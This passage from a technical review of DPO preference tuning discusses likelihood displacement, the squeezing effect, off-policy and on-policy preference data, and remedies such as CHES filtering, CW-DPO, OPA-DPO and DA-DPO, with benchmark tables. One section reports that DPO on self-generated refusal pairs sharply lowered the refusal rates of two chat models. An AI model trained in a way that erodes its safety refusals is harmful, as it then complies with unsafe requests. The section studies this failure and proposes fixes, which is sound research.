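| (1, 0) | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.06 | 0.693 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.668 |
| (1, 1) | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 | 0.644 |
| (1, 2) | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.87 | 0.598 |

By the third row, the probability of the chosen answer has fallen from 0.47 to 0.42 and that of the rejected answer from 0.47 to 0.16, while the probability of "red" has risen from 0.06 to 0.42. In the fourth row, the loss is the lowest in the table, but the model would almost always answer "red", which is neither the chosen nor the rejected answer.

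The output vectors for "silver" and "grey" have the same first coordinate, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. Moving in the direction that remains leaves the score of "silver" at 2 but raises the score of "red" by 2 for every unit of movement. If the vector for "red" had pointed the other way, the probability of "silver" would have risen steadily.

In the example, the probability of "silver" rises at first because "grey" loses probability faster than "red" gains it. *3D-Properties* (2024) reports that the likelihood of chosen answers in its experiments also rises early in training and declines later. A check early in training could therefore miss the problem.

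### Likelihood displacement in text-only models

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. By their definition, it occurs when training lowers both the preference loss and the average log-probability of the chosen answers. They call it benign when the answers that gain probability are about as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

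Earlier explanations for the drop in probability were limited model capacity, interference between many training examples, or long answers. Razin and colleagues removed these factors by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. Each prompt was a statement that the model had to agree or disagree with. They gave three text-only models a round of SFT, then trained them with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt. They repeated the experiment with ten prompts for each pair of answers.

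The probability of the chosen token still fell, by at least 0.21 in every case. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the displacement was benign because the tokens that gained probability were variants such as lower-case "yes". When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. Training a model to prefer one of two answers with similar meanings can thus make the opposite of both more likely, much as training on "silver" and "grey" made "red" more likely.

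Razin and colleagues also proved which tokens gain probability in a simplified setting, where training steps are very small and training can change hidden states freely. For one-token answers, a token gains more the better its output vector aligns with the chosen token's output vector minus the rejected token's. The chosen token gains less probability, or loses it, when its output vector has a large inner product with the rejected token's, and when the output vectors of already probable tokens align with that difference. In a real network the hidden states depend on shared weights, so the theorems are only a guide.

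For longer answers, the similarity of the hidden states matters as well. Razin and colleagues condense it into the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}(y_w,y_l)=H_w\!\cdot H_l-\|H_w\|^2$$

where $H_w$ is the sum of the hidden states at each position of the chosen answer, and $H_l$ the same for the rejected one. The formula has the same shape as the condition for a falling chosen answer, $g_w\cdot g_l-\|g_w\|^2>0$, but it is cheaper to compute because it needs no gradients.

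To test the score, they trained models on sets of 512 pairs taken from different points in the CHES ranking of UltraFeedback, a text-only preference dataset. The higher the CHES scores in a set, the more probability the chosen answers lost. In the lowest-scoring sets, chosen answers became more probable, so the fall is not inevitable. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other did not predict displacement.

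That last result matters for VLMs because many hallucination pairs differ by only a few words, and this similarity does not necessarily mean that training on them will lower the probability of the good answer. Length may be a better warning sign, since the rejected answer was often longer than the chosen one in high-scoring pairs. A caption with an invented object, like the one that adds a bowl of fruit to the kitchen counter, is usually longer than its correction.

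### When displacement undoes safety training

Razin and colleagues found serious harm when they trained two chat models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two answers to each request from the model itself and preferred refusals to compliance. The models already refused most requests, so both answers were refusals for more than 70% of them. In those cases, a separate reward model picked the better answer.

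DPO on these pairs lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%, with similar drops on test prompts. The models had written both answers in each pair themselves, so off-policy data can't be the only cause of displacement.

The proposed remedy is to filter the data. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but keeping more made refusal rates fall again. Adding a supervised term to the loss also prevented the drop, but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

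Discarding 85% or more of a dataset is a serious drawback, and it may be unnecessary for many purposes. Razin and colleagues note that DPO has improved general instruction following in many models, which suggests that displacement is often harmless in that setting. For a VLM trained on image descriptions, shifting probability from one accurate caption to another would do no harm.

### The squeezing effect

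Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, explain the loss of probability differently, starting with what happens when training pushes down a single token. The gradient lowers that token's score and raises every other token's score in proportion to its current probability, so the most probable of the others gets the largest increase.

Suppose four candidate words have probabilities 0.80, 0.10, 0.09 and 0.01, and a training step of size 1 on the scores lowers the probability of the last word. Its score falls by 0.99, while the other scores rise by 0.80, 0.10 and 0.09. The new probabilities are about 0.893, 0.055, 0.049 and 0.002. The rejected word's probability fell by less than one percentage point, but the most likely word's rose by about nine. Nearly all of that increase came from the two middle words, which the step had not targeted.

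Ren and Sutherland call this the squeezing effect and prove it for a simple classifier with a softmax output. In that setting, the most likely option always gains probability and the rejected option always loses it. The effect is stronger when the distribution is already peaked and when the rejected option is already unlikely, which is one reason to worry about off-policy pairs.

The proof covers only the downward push, but DPO also pushes the chosen answer up. If the chosen and rejected tokens compete at the same position, the two pushes cancel out for every other token, and an update to the scores alone would always make the chosen token more probable. Squeezing therefore needs longer answers. Once the two answers diverge, DPO pushes down the rejected answer's tokens with no matching upward push at the same position, and shared weights can carry the effect over to the chosen answer. The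 evidence for this carry-over comes from experiments, not the proof.

Ren and Sutherland trained small text-only models, with between 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, on 5,000 preference pairs. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probability of several kinds of answer, including the chosen and rejected answers and paraphrases of both. All of these fell during DPO. Meanwhile, the log-probability of the most probable token at each position, given the chosen answer's text up to that point, rose from a total of −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. These tokens don't necessarily form a good answer, and Ren and Sutherland suggest that this concentration of probability may explain why some tuned models repeat phrases. Eight passes is a long run, and they attribute the fall in chosen answers to running DPO for too long.

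Their remedy is to run SFT on both the chosen and the rejected answers before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO starts to push them down. After SFT alone, this model was slightly worse than one trained only on the chosen answers, winning 47% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as the judge and 60% with Claude.

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, using it to identify harmful tokens before an update. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) treats squeezing and likelihood displacement as the same phenomenon. It traces both to directions in which the loss curves sharply, where the downward push makes errors grow fastest. But squeezing moves probability to whatever the model already favours, whereas in Razin and colleagues'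 account of likelihood displacement, it can go to an answer that was improbable before, as "red" was.

Removing the downward push altogether might do more harm than good. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) finds signs that this push helps DPO generalise beyond the training data better than SFT does.

### Evidence from a vision-language model

Zhang, Cai and colleagues, in *Dynamics-Aware Preference Optimization for Vision-Language Models*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, looked for squeezing in Qwen2.5-VL-72B. They propose a two-stage method, cooling-weighted DPO (CW-DPO). The first stage is a modified form of SFT. The second is DPO with the rejected answer's log-ratio multiplied by a cooling weight:

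$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CW}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-w_c\,\rho(y_l)]\big),\qquad w_c=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar\ell(y_l)-\ell_{\mathrm{floor}}}{\tau}\right)$$

Here $\bar\ell(y_l)$ is the average log-probability per token of the rejected answer under the current model, $\ell_{\mathrm{floor}}$ is a threshold and $\tau$ sets how sharply the weight changes around it. With the defaults $\ell_{\mathrm{floor}} = -3$ and $\tau = 1$, a rejected caption averaging −1 per token has a weight of 0.88, while one averaging −6 has a weight of 0.05. The method therefore largely stops lowering the probability of captions that are already very unlikely under the model.

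Plain DPO has its own damping factor, $1-a$, but this factor depends on how far the model has moved from the reference. An absurd caption that was just as improbable under the reference model has a log-ratio of zero, so at the start of training DPO pushes it down as hard as any other. *DPO-Shift* also shrinks the rejected term, but by the same factor for every pair. Its one-step analysis shows that when the two gradients are aligned, the chosen answer gains probability but the gap between the answers usually grows more slowly.

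Zhang and colleagues monitored training with probes, which track the log-probabilities of chosen and rejected captions on held-out examples. To measure squeezing, they trained the model on 10,000 simple captioning examples and compared its output distributions on 1,000 others before and after. With plain DPO, about 45% of the probability moved to different tokens, compared with about 15% for CW-DPO. The top token often had more than 80% of the probability after training, compared with 50–60% for CW-DPO. The gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.12 to 0.25.

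These measurements are good evidence that DPO can concentrate a VLM's probability on its top-ranked tokens. They do not establish likelihood displacement, because the distribution can become more peaked while the chosen captions also become more probable. Demonstrating displacement would require comparing the log-probabilities of the chosen captions before and after training.

| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Untuned | SFT | Plain DPO | CW-DPO |
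|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions, BLEU-4 | 31.2 | 35.2 | 33.5 | 39.6 |
| COCO captions, CIDEr | 128.8 | 136.5 | 136.9 | 142.6 |
| Captions of unfamiliar objects (NoCaps), CIDEr | 117.6 | 120.1 | 119.8 | 123.7 |
| MMMU, accuracy | 70.2 | 71.8 | 71.1 | 74.6 |
| MMBench, accuracy | 84.9 | 86.2 | 84.9 | 89.6 |

BLEU-4 and CIDEr measure how closely a caption matches human ones. MMMU and MMBench test tasks outside the preference data, which consisted only of caption pairs. On both, plain DPO did no worse than the untuned model. However, plain DPO in the ablation experiments starts from a model that has already had SFT, so the SFT model is probably the fairer baseline. Plain DPO scored 0.7 points lower than the SFT model on MMMU and 1.3 points lower on MMBench. These scores are averages over five runs, but the gaps are small, and the one on MMMU could well be noise.

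It is also unclear how much of CW-DPO's advantage comes from preventing squeezing. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning*, an earlier version of the same work, names the cooling weight as the main source of the gains. But replacing that weight with a constant lowered the score by only 1.0 point on MMMU and 1.3 on MMBench, whereas leaving out the first stage lowered it by 2.8 and 3.3. The first stage is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues describe it as keeping enough probability on rejected answers, but the penalty in their formula applies when those answers become too probable, so it lowers their probability.

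Another result fits the squeezing account poorly. The earlier version repeats the experiment with rejected captions that the model generated by beam search, which searches for high-probability text. Pushing down probable captions should cause little squeezing, but plain DPO scored slightly lower on CIDEr with these captions (135.5) than with captions that GPT-4 had altered (137.2). The earlier version attributes this to beam search producing many easy negatives, meaning captions to which the model already assigns low probability, but beam search normally selects high-probability captions.

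None of these studies links displacement to a loss on an off-target visual task, such as the 16.7-point fall on GQA after DPO on LLaVA-1.5-7B. Squeezing alone would not easily explain such a loss, because models usually give their most probable answer on short-answer tests, and making that answer more probable does not change it. The score falls only if a wrong answer overtakes the right one, as "red" overtook "silver". To test whether this happens, researchers could record the probabilities of the right answer and competing answers on each GQA question before and after DPO, and compare models trained on pairs with high and low CHES scores.

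## Preference pairs that the model would not have written itself

Preference data can contain answers that the model would hardly ever produce, or images and questions unlike those that users bring. Either problem can occur without the other. If developers sample both answers from the model but only ask it to describe holiday photographs, the answers are on-policy but the prompts are narrow. If another model answers a broad sample of users' questions, the prompts are realistic but the answers are off-policy.

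### The cost of an unlikely answer

Yang and colleagues argue that DPO can hardly learn a chosen answer that the reference model would almost never write. Their argument starts from the KL penalty in the RLHF objective, which for a single prompt is

$$\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}$$

If an answer's probability under the reference model approaches zero while the new model gives it a fixed positive probability, its term in the sum grows without limit. They conclude that no model trained on this objective can learn such an answer.

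The penalty is large but finite, because a softmax gives every answer some probability. The best model under the objective multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's reward, and rescales. Suppose a corrected caption is $e^{60}$ times less probable than the model's usual one, a difference of one unit of log-probability per token over 60 tokens. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the two captions become equally probable only if the correction's reward is 6 units higher, which in the Bradley–Terry model means that people prefer it 99.75% of the time. If they prefer it 90% of the time, the reward gap is 2.2 and the correction remains about $e^{38}$ times less probable, so an ordinary preference is too weak to make a very unusual answer common.

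DPO on a finite dataset can move past that optimum. When each pair has a single label, the loss keeps falling as the reward gap between the two answers widens, so no finite gap minimizes it. How much the chosen answer's probability rises depends on the gradient and the length of the run.

### Whether the gradient vanishes

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim in *P2-DPO*, that the gradient itself vanishes for off-policy answers. The DPO gradient is weighted by $1-a=\sigma(-\beta[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)])$. They reason that as the reference probability of the chosen answer goes to zero, its log-ratio $\rho(y_w)$ goes to infinity and the weight goes to zero.

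A low reference probability does not by itself bring the weight close to zero. Every log-ratio is zero at the start of training, however improbable the answer, so the weight starts at 0.5. *P2-DPO* argues from a case where the reference probability falls while the current model's probability stays fixed, which cannot happen before the first update. Yang and colleagues correctly give the starting weight as 0.5, but claim that a single step then makes the chosen log-ratio so large that the weight falls towards zero while the answer is still too improbable for the model to produce.

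Measurements in *3D-Properties* support part of that account. In one experiment, a text-only model, Baichuan2-33B, learned from pairs in which the chosen answer was a worked solution from a mathematics dataset and the rejected answer was the model's own. The average log-probability per token rose from −1.43 to −1.27 for the worked solutions and fell from −0.35 to −0.43 for the model's own answers. Over a 200-token solution, these changes add up to log-ratios of about +32 and −15. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the weight would then be about 0.01, so the gradient would have almost vanished even though the worked solution is still much less probable per token than the rejected answer. DPO therefore almost stops updating the model on a pair once the chosen answer has gained enough relative to its own starting point, whether or not the model would ever write it. Reaching that point takes many small updates,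 however.

The same measurements are evidence against the claim that DPO cannot learn off-policy answers at all. The worked solutions became more probable in all four runs that used them as chosen answers. When both answers in a pair came from Baichuan2-33B, the chosen answers became slightly less probable, which is the likelihood displacement described in the previous section.

### Supervised training on the corrections first

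Yang and colleagues propose on-policy alignment DPO (OPA-DPO), which changes the model before DPO begins so that the corrected answers are no longer unlikely. They sampled answers to 4,800 image prompts from each of two VLMs, LLaVA-1.5 7B and 13B. GPT-4V rated every sentence for hallucination and rewrote the faulty ones with as few changes as possible. The team then used supervised LoRA training for two passes over the rewritten answers and good answers already in the dataset. The resulting model was both the starting point and the reference model for four passes of DPO, with the original answers as the rejected ones.

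The DPO stage also includes an anchor, a term that penalises the model if a chosen answer loses probability. When Yang and colleagues removed it, the share of the 7B model's AMBER descriptions that fell into endless repetition rose from 0.6% to 6.7%.

The test of whether the model had learned the corrections used 200 answers that GPT-4V had revised heavily. DPO without the supervised step left the average log-probability of these answers almost unchanged, while the full method raised it clearly. Measured by KL divergence per token along the same answers, DPO alone moved the 7B model 0.039 from the original. The supervised step moved it 0.276, and DPO after that step moved it only 0.025 from the supervised model. The 13B model showed the same pattern, at 0.044, 0.174 and 0.036.

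The supervised step therefore produces most of the change in the model. Yang and colleagues see this as evidence that the KL constraint restricts DPO. The learning rate could also explain it, since their supervised training started at a rate 20 times as high as their DPO training. Running DPO alone at a higher rate would help separate the two explanations.

The distance from the original model is itself a concern for regressions. On these answers, the finished 7B model is 0.371 from the original, more than nine times as far as after DPO alone, and the 13B model is about six times as far. The reference model has also changed, so the DPO stage now ties the model to its behaviour after supervised training rather than to its original behaviour.

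| Measure | Original | DPO without the supervised step | Supervised step only | Both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B: Object HalBench, % of descriptions with an invented object | 55.7 | 23.0 | 28.0 | 13.0 |
| 7B: AMBER, % of descriptions with a hallucination | 34.7 | 22.6 | 23.2 | 11.6 |
| 7B: AMBER, % of real objects mentioned | 51.6 | 48.0 | 52.8 | 47.9 |
| 7B: POPE accuracy, hardest subset | 84.9 | – | 82.5 | 82.6 |
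| 13B: Object HalBench, % of descriptions with an invented object | 51.0 | 32.7 | 31.3 | 16.3 |
| 13B: AMBER, % of descriptions with a hallucination | 31.8 | 27.5 | 21.4 | 12.8 |
| 13B: AMBER, % of real objects mentioned | 51.9 | 50.4 | 54.1 | 48.3 |
| 13B: POPE accuracy, hardest subset | 85.5 | – | 83.6 | 82.6 |

On both models, the two steps together roughly halved hallucination compared with either step alone. This is strong evidence that the supervised step helps, but the benefit may not come only from making the data on-policy, because the step also adds two passes of training on good answers. The training set was small, at 4,800 samples, yet the two steps together still produced fewer hallucinations with half of it than DPO alone did with all of it.

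Coverage of real objects rose slightly after supervised training but fell after DPO. Yang and colleagues describe the final models as somewhat conservative, leaving out uncertain details. POPE accuracy fell by two to three points, and on the 7B model the whole drop had appeared by the end of the supervised step. The models answered "yes" less often, which raised precision from 89% to 96% on the 7B model but made them miss objects that were present.

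Yang and colleagues checked general helpfulness with LLaVA-Bench, where the 7B model's score barely changed (83.0 to 83.2) and the 13B model's score rose from 82.9 to 85.5. LLaVA-Bench has only 60 open-ended tasks, so it could not reveal a loss like the one on GQA after plain DPO. When Kong and colleagues applied OPA-DPO to MM-Eureka-7B, the model became worse at reading text in images.

### Pairs made by altering the image

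Developers can avoid unlikely answers by sampling both answers in a pair from the model. RLAIF-V, which does this, reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's Object HalBench descriptions with an invented object to 16.0% in Yang and colleagues' tests, a far lower share than with most other methods they compared. But it used 16,000 samples, and they point out that both answers may contain the same mistake, such as a bowl of fruit that isn't on the kitchen counter. Training on that pair then does nothing to correct the mistake.

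P2-DPO gets better and worse answers from one model by changing its image input. For the first kind of pair, the method finds the region that the model attends to most when answering. The model then generates the chosen answer from the image plus an enlarged view of that region, and the rejected answer from the image with that region partly erased. For the second kind, the model generates the rejected answer from a noisy copy of the image. It generates the chosen answer from the clean image, using a decoding rule that favours words that are more likely given the clean image than the noisy one. A filter then discards pairs in which either answer is too improbable or the gap between the answers' log-probabilities falls outside a set range.

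Zhang and colleagues call these pairs on-policy by definition, but they are on-policy only in a loose sense. The model wrote the chosen answer with extra visual help or under an altered decoding rule. DPO then trains it to give that answer to the original image and question, where the answer may be less likely. The filter limits this mismatch. Zhang and colleagues report better results on hallucination benchmarks than methods that rely on human feedback, but those benchmarks measure the target behaviour, so the comparison gives little information about losses on other tasks.

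### When the model's own answers are the better source

The most direct comparison of answer sources in *3D-Properties* uses text-only models and mathematics problems. The chosen answers come from either Baichuan2-33B or the worked solutions in the MATH dataset, and the rejected answers come from either Baichuan2-33B or Qwen-7B, a weaker model. All runs use plain DPO. GPT-4 grades solutions to held-out MATH problems and to SuperCLUE-Math, a second problem set not used in training.

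| Chosen answer / rejected answer | 13B: MATH | 13B: SuperCLUE-Math | 33B: MATH | 33B: SuperCLUE-Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO, % with full marks | 6.0 | 46.3 | 25.7 | 79.5 |
| Baichuan / Baichuan | 7.9 | 52.8 | 29.9 | 80.2 |
| Worked solution / Baichuan | 4.8 | 47.9 | 29.2 | 72.2 |
| Baichuan / Qwen | 4.3 | 41.2 | 28.2 | 74.8 |
| Worked solution / Qwen | 3.2 | 39.5 | 28.6 | 80.2 |

Training on pairs written entirely by Baichuan gave the best or joint best results on every test. The 33B model also clearly regressed outside the training data when worked solutions were used as chosen answers and the model's own mistakes as rejected ones, which is a common recipe. Its MATH score rose by 3.5 points, but its score on the other problem set fell by 7.3.

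More off-policy data did not always do more damage. Pairs with no Baichuan answers did not lower the 33B model's SuperCLUE-Math score, but they were the worst choice for the 13B model. The 13B model's "on-policy" answers also came from the 33B model, on the grounds that the two had the same training data. The 13B model assigned these answers a much lower log-probability (−0.92 per token, compared with −0.36 for the 33B model), and some of its improvement may come from imitating a stronger model.

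Model-written answers are also limited by the model's own ability. *InCo-DPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a lightly tuned, text-only version of Mistral 7B by comparing pairs sampled from the model itself with pairs sampled from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B. In both cases, a reward model picked the best and worst of five answers. The pairs from the stronger model gave clearly better results on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of 805 chat prompts on which a GPT-4 model compares each answer with a reference answer.

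For models that had already been extensively tuned, the order reversed, and their own pairs did slightly better than Qwen's. On AlpacaEval, Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 22.6 to 46.9 with Qwen's pairs and to 48.1 with its own. Gemma-2-9B-it rose from 47.9 to 65.8 with Qwen's pairs and to 68.4 with its own. The choice of outside model mattered more, since pairs from another strong model, Athene-70B, brought Gemma only to 57.2.

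InCo-DPO combines the two sources within one answer. The stronger model writes the first two to eight tokens, and the model being tuned continues from there. On AlpacaEval this brought Llama to 50.6 and Gemma to 71.9. Wang and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and opening length for their own method but took the settings for on-policy DPO from earlier work, so the comparison somewhat favours InCo-DPO. One of their examples also suggests a risk of hallucination. The model declined when asked to recount a specific event, but when given the opening "A few years ago" it described one in detail, and the reward model scored this answer higher. A similar opening in an image description could lead a VLM to invent something that the reward model then scores higher.

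### How the stage of training changes the answer

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, gave text-only models two rounds of DPO to test both sources at different points in training. Each round used either existing answers from UltraFeedback or new answers sampled from the model. One preference model labelled all the pairs, so the standard of judgement was the same for both sources.

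| AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B, after SFT only | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
| One round, stored answers | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 |
| One round, own answers | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 |
| Stored, then stored | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 |
| Stored, then own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 |
| Own, then stored | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 |

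Llama-3, already well tuned, gained more from its own answers every time. Zephyr gained more from stored answers in the first round, but much more from its own after that. Phi-2 hardly improved with either, and its small differences could be noise.

Sun and colleagues explain this by proposing that training has two stages. A weak model first needs varied answers, because it rarely produces good ones by itself. Once it can, high-quality answers help more. They tested the idea by training Zephyr on answers from Llama-3, which are off-policy for Zephyr but better and less varied than the stored UltraFeedback answers. In the first round, Llama's answers raised the win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for the stored answers. In the second round, after a first round on stored answers, they raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0. The benefit therefore depends on more than whether the answers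 are off-policy. However, Llama's answers differ from the stored ones in both quality and variety, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes.

In Sun and colleagues' test, the preference model compares the model's own answers with the stored answers to the same prompts, and developers use whichever source wins more often. They found that this picked the better source in eight of nine cases with DPO. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own answers, where its own answers won more often but the stored ones gave a larger gain.

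This also fits the result for Mistral, but that result comes from the same project as Zephyr, so the two findings on lightly tuned models are not fully independent. Applying the theory to LLaVA-1.5 would mean checking whether its own captions are already better than the available alternatives. The chat scores in both studies measure the behaviour that the pairs were meant to improve, so they do not show which source does less harm on other tasks. The evidence about on-policy reinforcement learning is more informative on that question.

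### Training on one kind of prompt and testing on another

Even when the model could have written the answers itself, the prompts may not cover its later use. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) trained two text-only base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, on preferences from one domain and tested them on another. The three shifts were from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, from answers on an engineering forum to answers on a cooking forum, and from safety on requests about cybercrime to safety on requests about violence.

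The experiments compared DPO, KTO, ORPO, PPO and GRPO. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad. ORPO adds a preference term to supervised training and needs no reference model. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms, which here used a reward model fitted to the preferences. For the first two experiments, a language model judged how often the tuned model's answer beat a human-written one. For safety, the measure was the number of answers that an automatic filter did not flag.

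The study's main measure is the gap between scores on the training domain and the new domain, which does not show whether tuning made the model worse on the new domain. Before any tuning, Llama won 45.0% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 16.0% on news, a gap of 29 points. Supervised training and KTO on Reddit data raised these figures to 81.1% and 51.1%. The gap barely changed, at 30 points, even though the model had become far better at summarising news.

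OLMo regressed on the cooking questions. It won 57.3% of these comparisons before tuning and 64.4% after supervised training on engineering answers. Preference training on the engineering forum then removed most or all of that gain, lowering the figure to 56.7% with DPO and to about 58% with KTO, PPO and GRPO. DPO brought no compensating improvement on engineering questions, where OLMo won 60.0% of comparisons, compared with 60.7% before any tuning. Llama did not regress in the same way, winning 62.0% on cooking after supervised training and DPO, compared with 61.4% before any tuning. The judge agreed with human raters in only 62–80% of cases on this task, about as often as the raters agreed with each other, so differences of a few points mean little.

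A comparable test for VLMs would train on preferences about one kind of image, such as household photographs, and test the same kind of question on another, such as charts. Li, Zhang and colleagues separated unfamiliar images from unfamiliar text in this way, but they studied supervised training, and preference training may have different effects. The DPO experiments on VLMs in earlier sections usually change the image, the question and the answer format together, so they cannot show which change caused a regression.

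Data from the new domain helped more than the choice of method. Karouzos and colleagues had a larger model answer prompts from the new domain, then treated its answers as chosen and the dataset's original answers as rejected. After DPO on these synthetic pairs, Llama's win rate on news was 78.5%, compared with 38.3% after training on Reddit data alone. Supervised training on the larger model's answers did better still, at 83.4%. These figures probably overstate the improvement in quality, because the training pairs favour model-written summaries over human ones, and a language model then compares the tuned model's summaries with human ones.

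Karouzos and colleagues also report that training on synthetic pairs caused mode collapse, where a model gives nearly the same answer every time. They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 prompts and compared their wording, meaning and logical content. Mode collapse matters more for open-ended descriptions than for questions with one right answer, and a score based on a single answer per prompt would not reveal it.

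## Easy pairs and preferences learned without looking at the image

A model can lower the DPO loss without getting any better at reading images. If most rejected answers contain obvious errors, the model can keep widening the gap between chosen and rejected answers on those pairs while learning little from the subtle ones. If the wording alone reveals which answer people chose, the model can learn the preference without using the image. Qiu and colleagues attribute the drops on GQA and SEED-Bench after plain DPO to the easy pairs. Other groups have studied preferences learned from wording alone, mostly as a cause of hallucination.

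### How DPO treats easy and hard pairs

Qiu and colleagues split their 180,000 corrupted pairs into 90% for training and 10% for validation. They divided the validation pairs into four equal buckets by difficulty and tracked the reward in each bucket while LLaVA-1.5-7B trained. The reward is the one implied by DPO, $\beta$ times an answer's log-ratio.

The dataset has no difficulty labels, so two existing models provide estimates. CLIP, which was trained to match images with captions, turns images and texts into vectors, and an answer's CLIP score is the cosine similarity between its vector and the image's. The second score is the log-probability that untuned LLaVA-1.5-7B assigns to the answer. A pair is easy when the chosen answer scores far higher than the rejected one. A large version of CLIP scored the chosen answer higher in 89% of caption pairs but only 59% of question-answering pairs,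 while LLaVA did so in 51% and 85%. The final difficulty score combines both, weighted by overall accuracy.

Rewards in the harder buckets stayed below those in the easier ones throughout training. Qiu and colleagues found that the area between the reward curves for the easiest and hardest buckets was larger under plain DPO than under their own method, DA-DPO.

They call this overfitting, but that term usually means that held-out results get worse as training continues, and here the rewards of easy held-out pairs kept rising. The curves show that DPO learns easy pairs faster than hard ones, which is nearly true by definition. The validation pairs also come from the same dataset as the training pairs, so the curves give no direct information about performance on GQA or SEED-Bench.

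### The reweighted loss

DA-DPO multiplies the margin of each pair by a factor $\hat\beta$ between 1 and 2:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DA}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat\beta\,\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big),\qquad \hat\beta=1+w_c\,\hat c+w_m\,\hat m$$

Here $\hat c$ and $\hat m$ are the CLIP and LLaVA score differences, rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the weights $w_c$ and $w_m$ add up to 1. The multiplier ranges from about 1 for the hardest pairs to about 2 for the easiest.

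This gives easy pairs less weight, as Qiu and colleagues describe, but only later in training. Let $u$ be the ordinary scaled margin, $\beta[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]$. With a multiplier $k$, a pair's weight in the gradient is proportional to $k\,\sigma(-ku)$.

| Margin $u$ | Push with multiplier 1 | Push with multiplier 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| 0.88 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
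| 2 | 0.12 | 0.04 |

The two pushes are equal when $2/(1+e^{2u})=1/(1+e^{u})$, which gives $e^u=1+\sqrt2$, or $u\approx0.88$. An easy pair therefore gets a stronger push than under plain DPO until its margin passes 0.88, and a weaker one after that. A higher multiplier works like a larger $\beta$, so DA-DPO limits how far easy pairs eventually move the model. This also shrinks the area between the reward curves, almost by construction.

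LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 62.0 on GQA before tuning, 45.3 after plain DPO and 59.8 after DA-DPO. Its SEED-Bench scores, in the same order, were 66.1, 57.8 and 64.8. It also hallucinated slightly less after DA-DPO than after plain DPO, inventing objects in 39.7% of Object HalBench descriptions instead of 43.3%. Its MME perception score did not recover, at 1,407 after DA-DPO and 1,409 after plain DPO, about 100 points below the untuned model. On the 13B model, DA-DPO raised the SEED-Bench score from 53.5 with plain DPO to 61.4, still six points below the untuned score. On LLaVA-OneVision, DA-DPO removed nearly all of the loss on GQA and SEED-Bench.

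The GQA comparison on the 7B model is less impressive than it looks, because the plain-DPO weights came from training with $\beta$ at 0.1, while DA-DPO used 0.2. Qiu and colleagues also ran both methods at several values of $\beta$:

| $\beta$ | GQA: plain DPO | GQA: DA-DPO | SEED-Bench: plain DPO | SEED-Bench: DA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 45.3 | 58.6 | 57.7 | 64.2 |
| 0.2 | 58.5 | 59.8 | 47.9 | 64.8 |
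| 0.3 | 56.8 | 56.4 | 54.7 | 58.4 |
| 0.4 | 58.9 | 58.4 | 55.4 | 62.2 |

Raising $\beta$ to 0.2 brings plain DPO to 58.5 on GQA, which accounts for most of the improvement. On SEED-Bench, DA-DPO scores between 3.7 and 16.9 points higher at every setting. Its multiplier averages about 1.5, so the fairest comparison for DA-DPO at 0.2 may be plain DPO at 0.3. DA-DPO then leads by 3 points on GQA and 10 on SEED-Bench. The SEED-Bench scores also change erratically with $\beta$, so single runs probably vary by several points. The benefit looks real on SEED-Bench but may be small on GQA.

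In a smaller test, Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL 3B on 50,000 of the pairs. With DA-DPO, SEED-Bench held steady at 76, but GQA fell from 62.5 to 56.4 and POPE from 88.6 to 80.6. They nevertheless report that DA-DPO preserved general ability. The POPE drop is larger than any in the plain-DPO runs on LLaVA.

### Deleting the easy pairs

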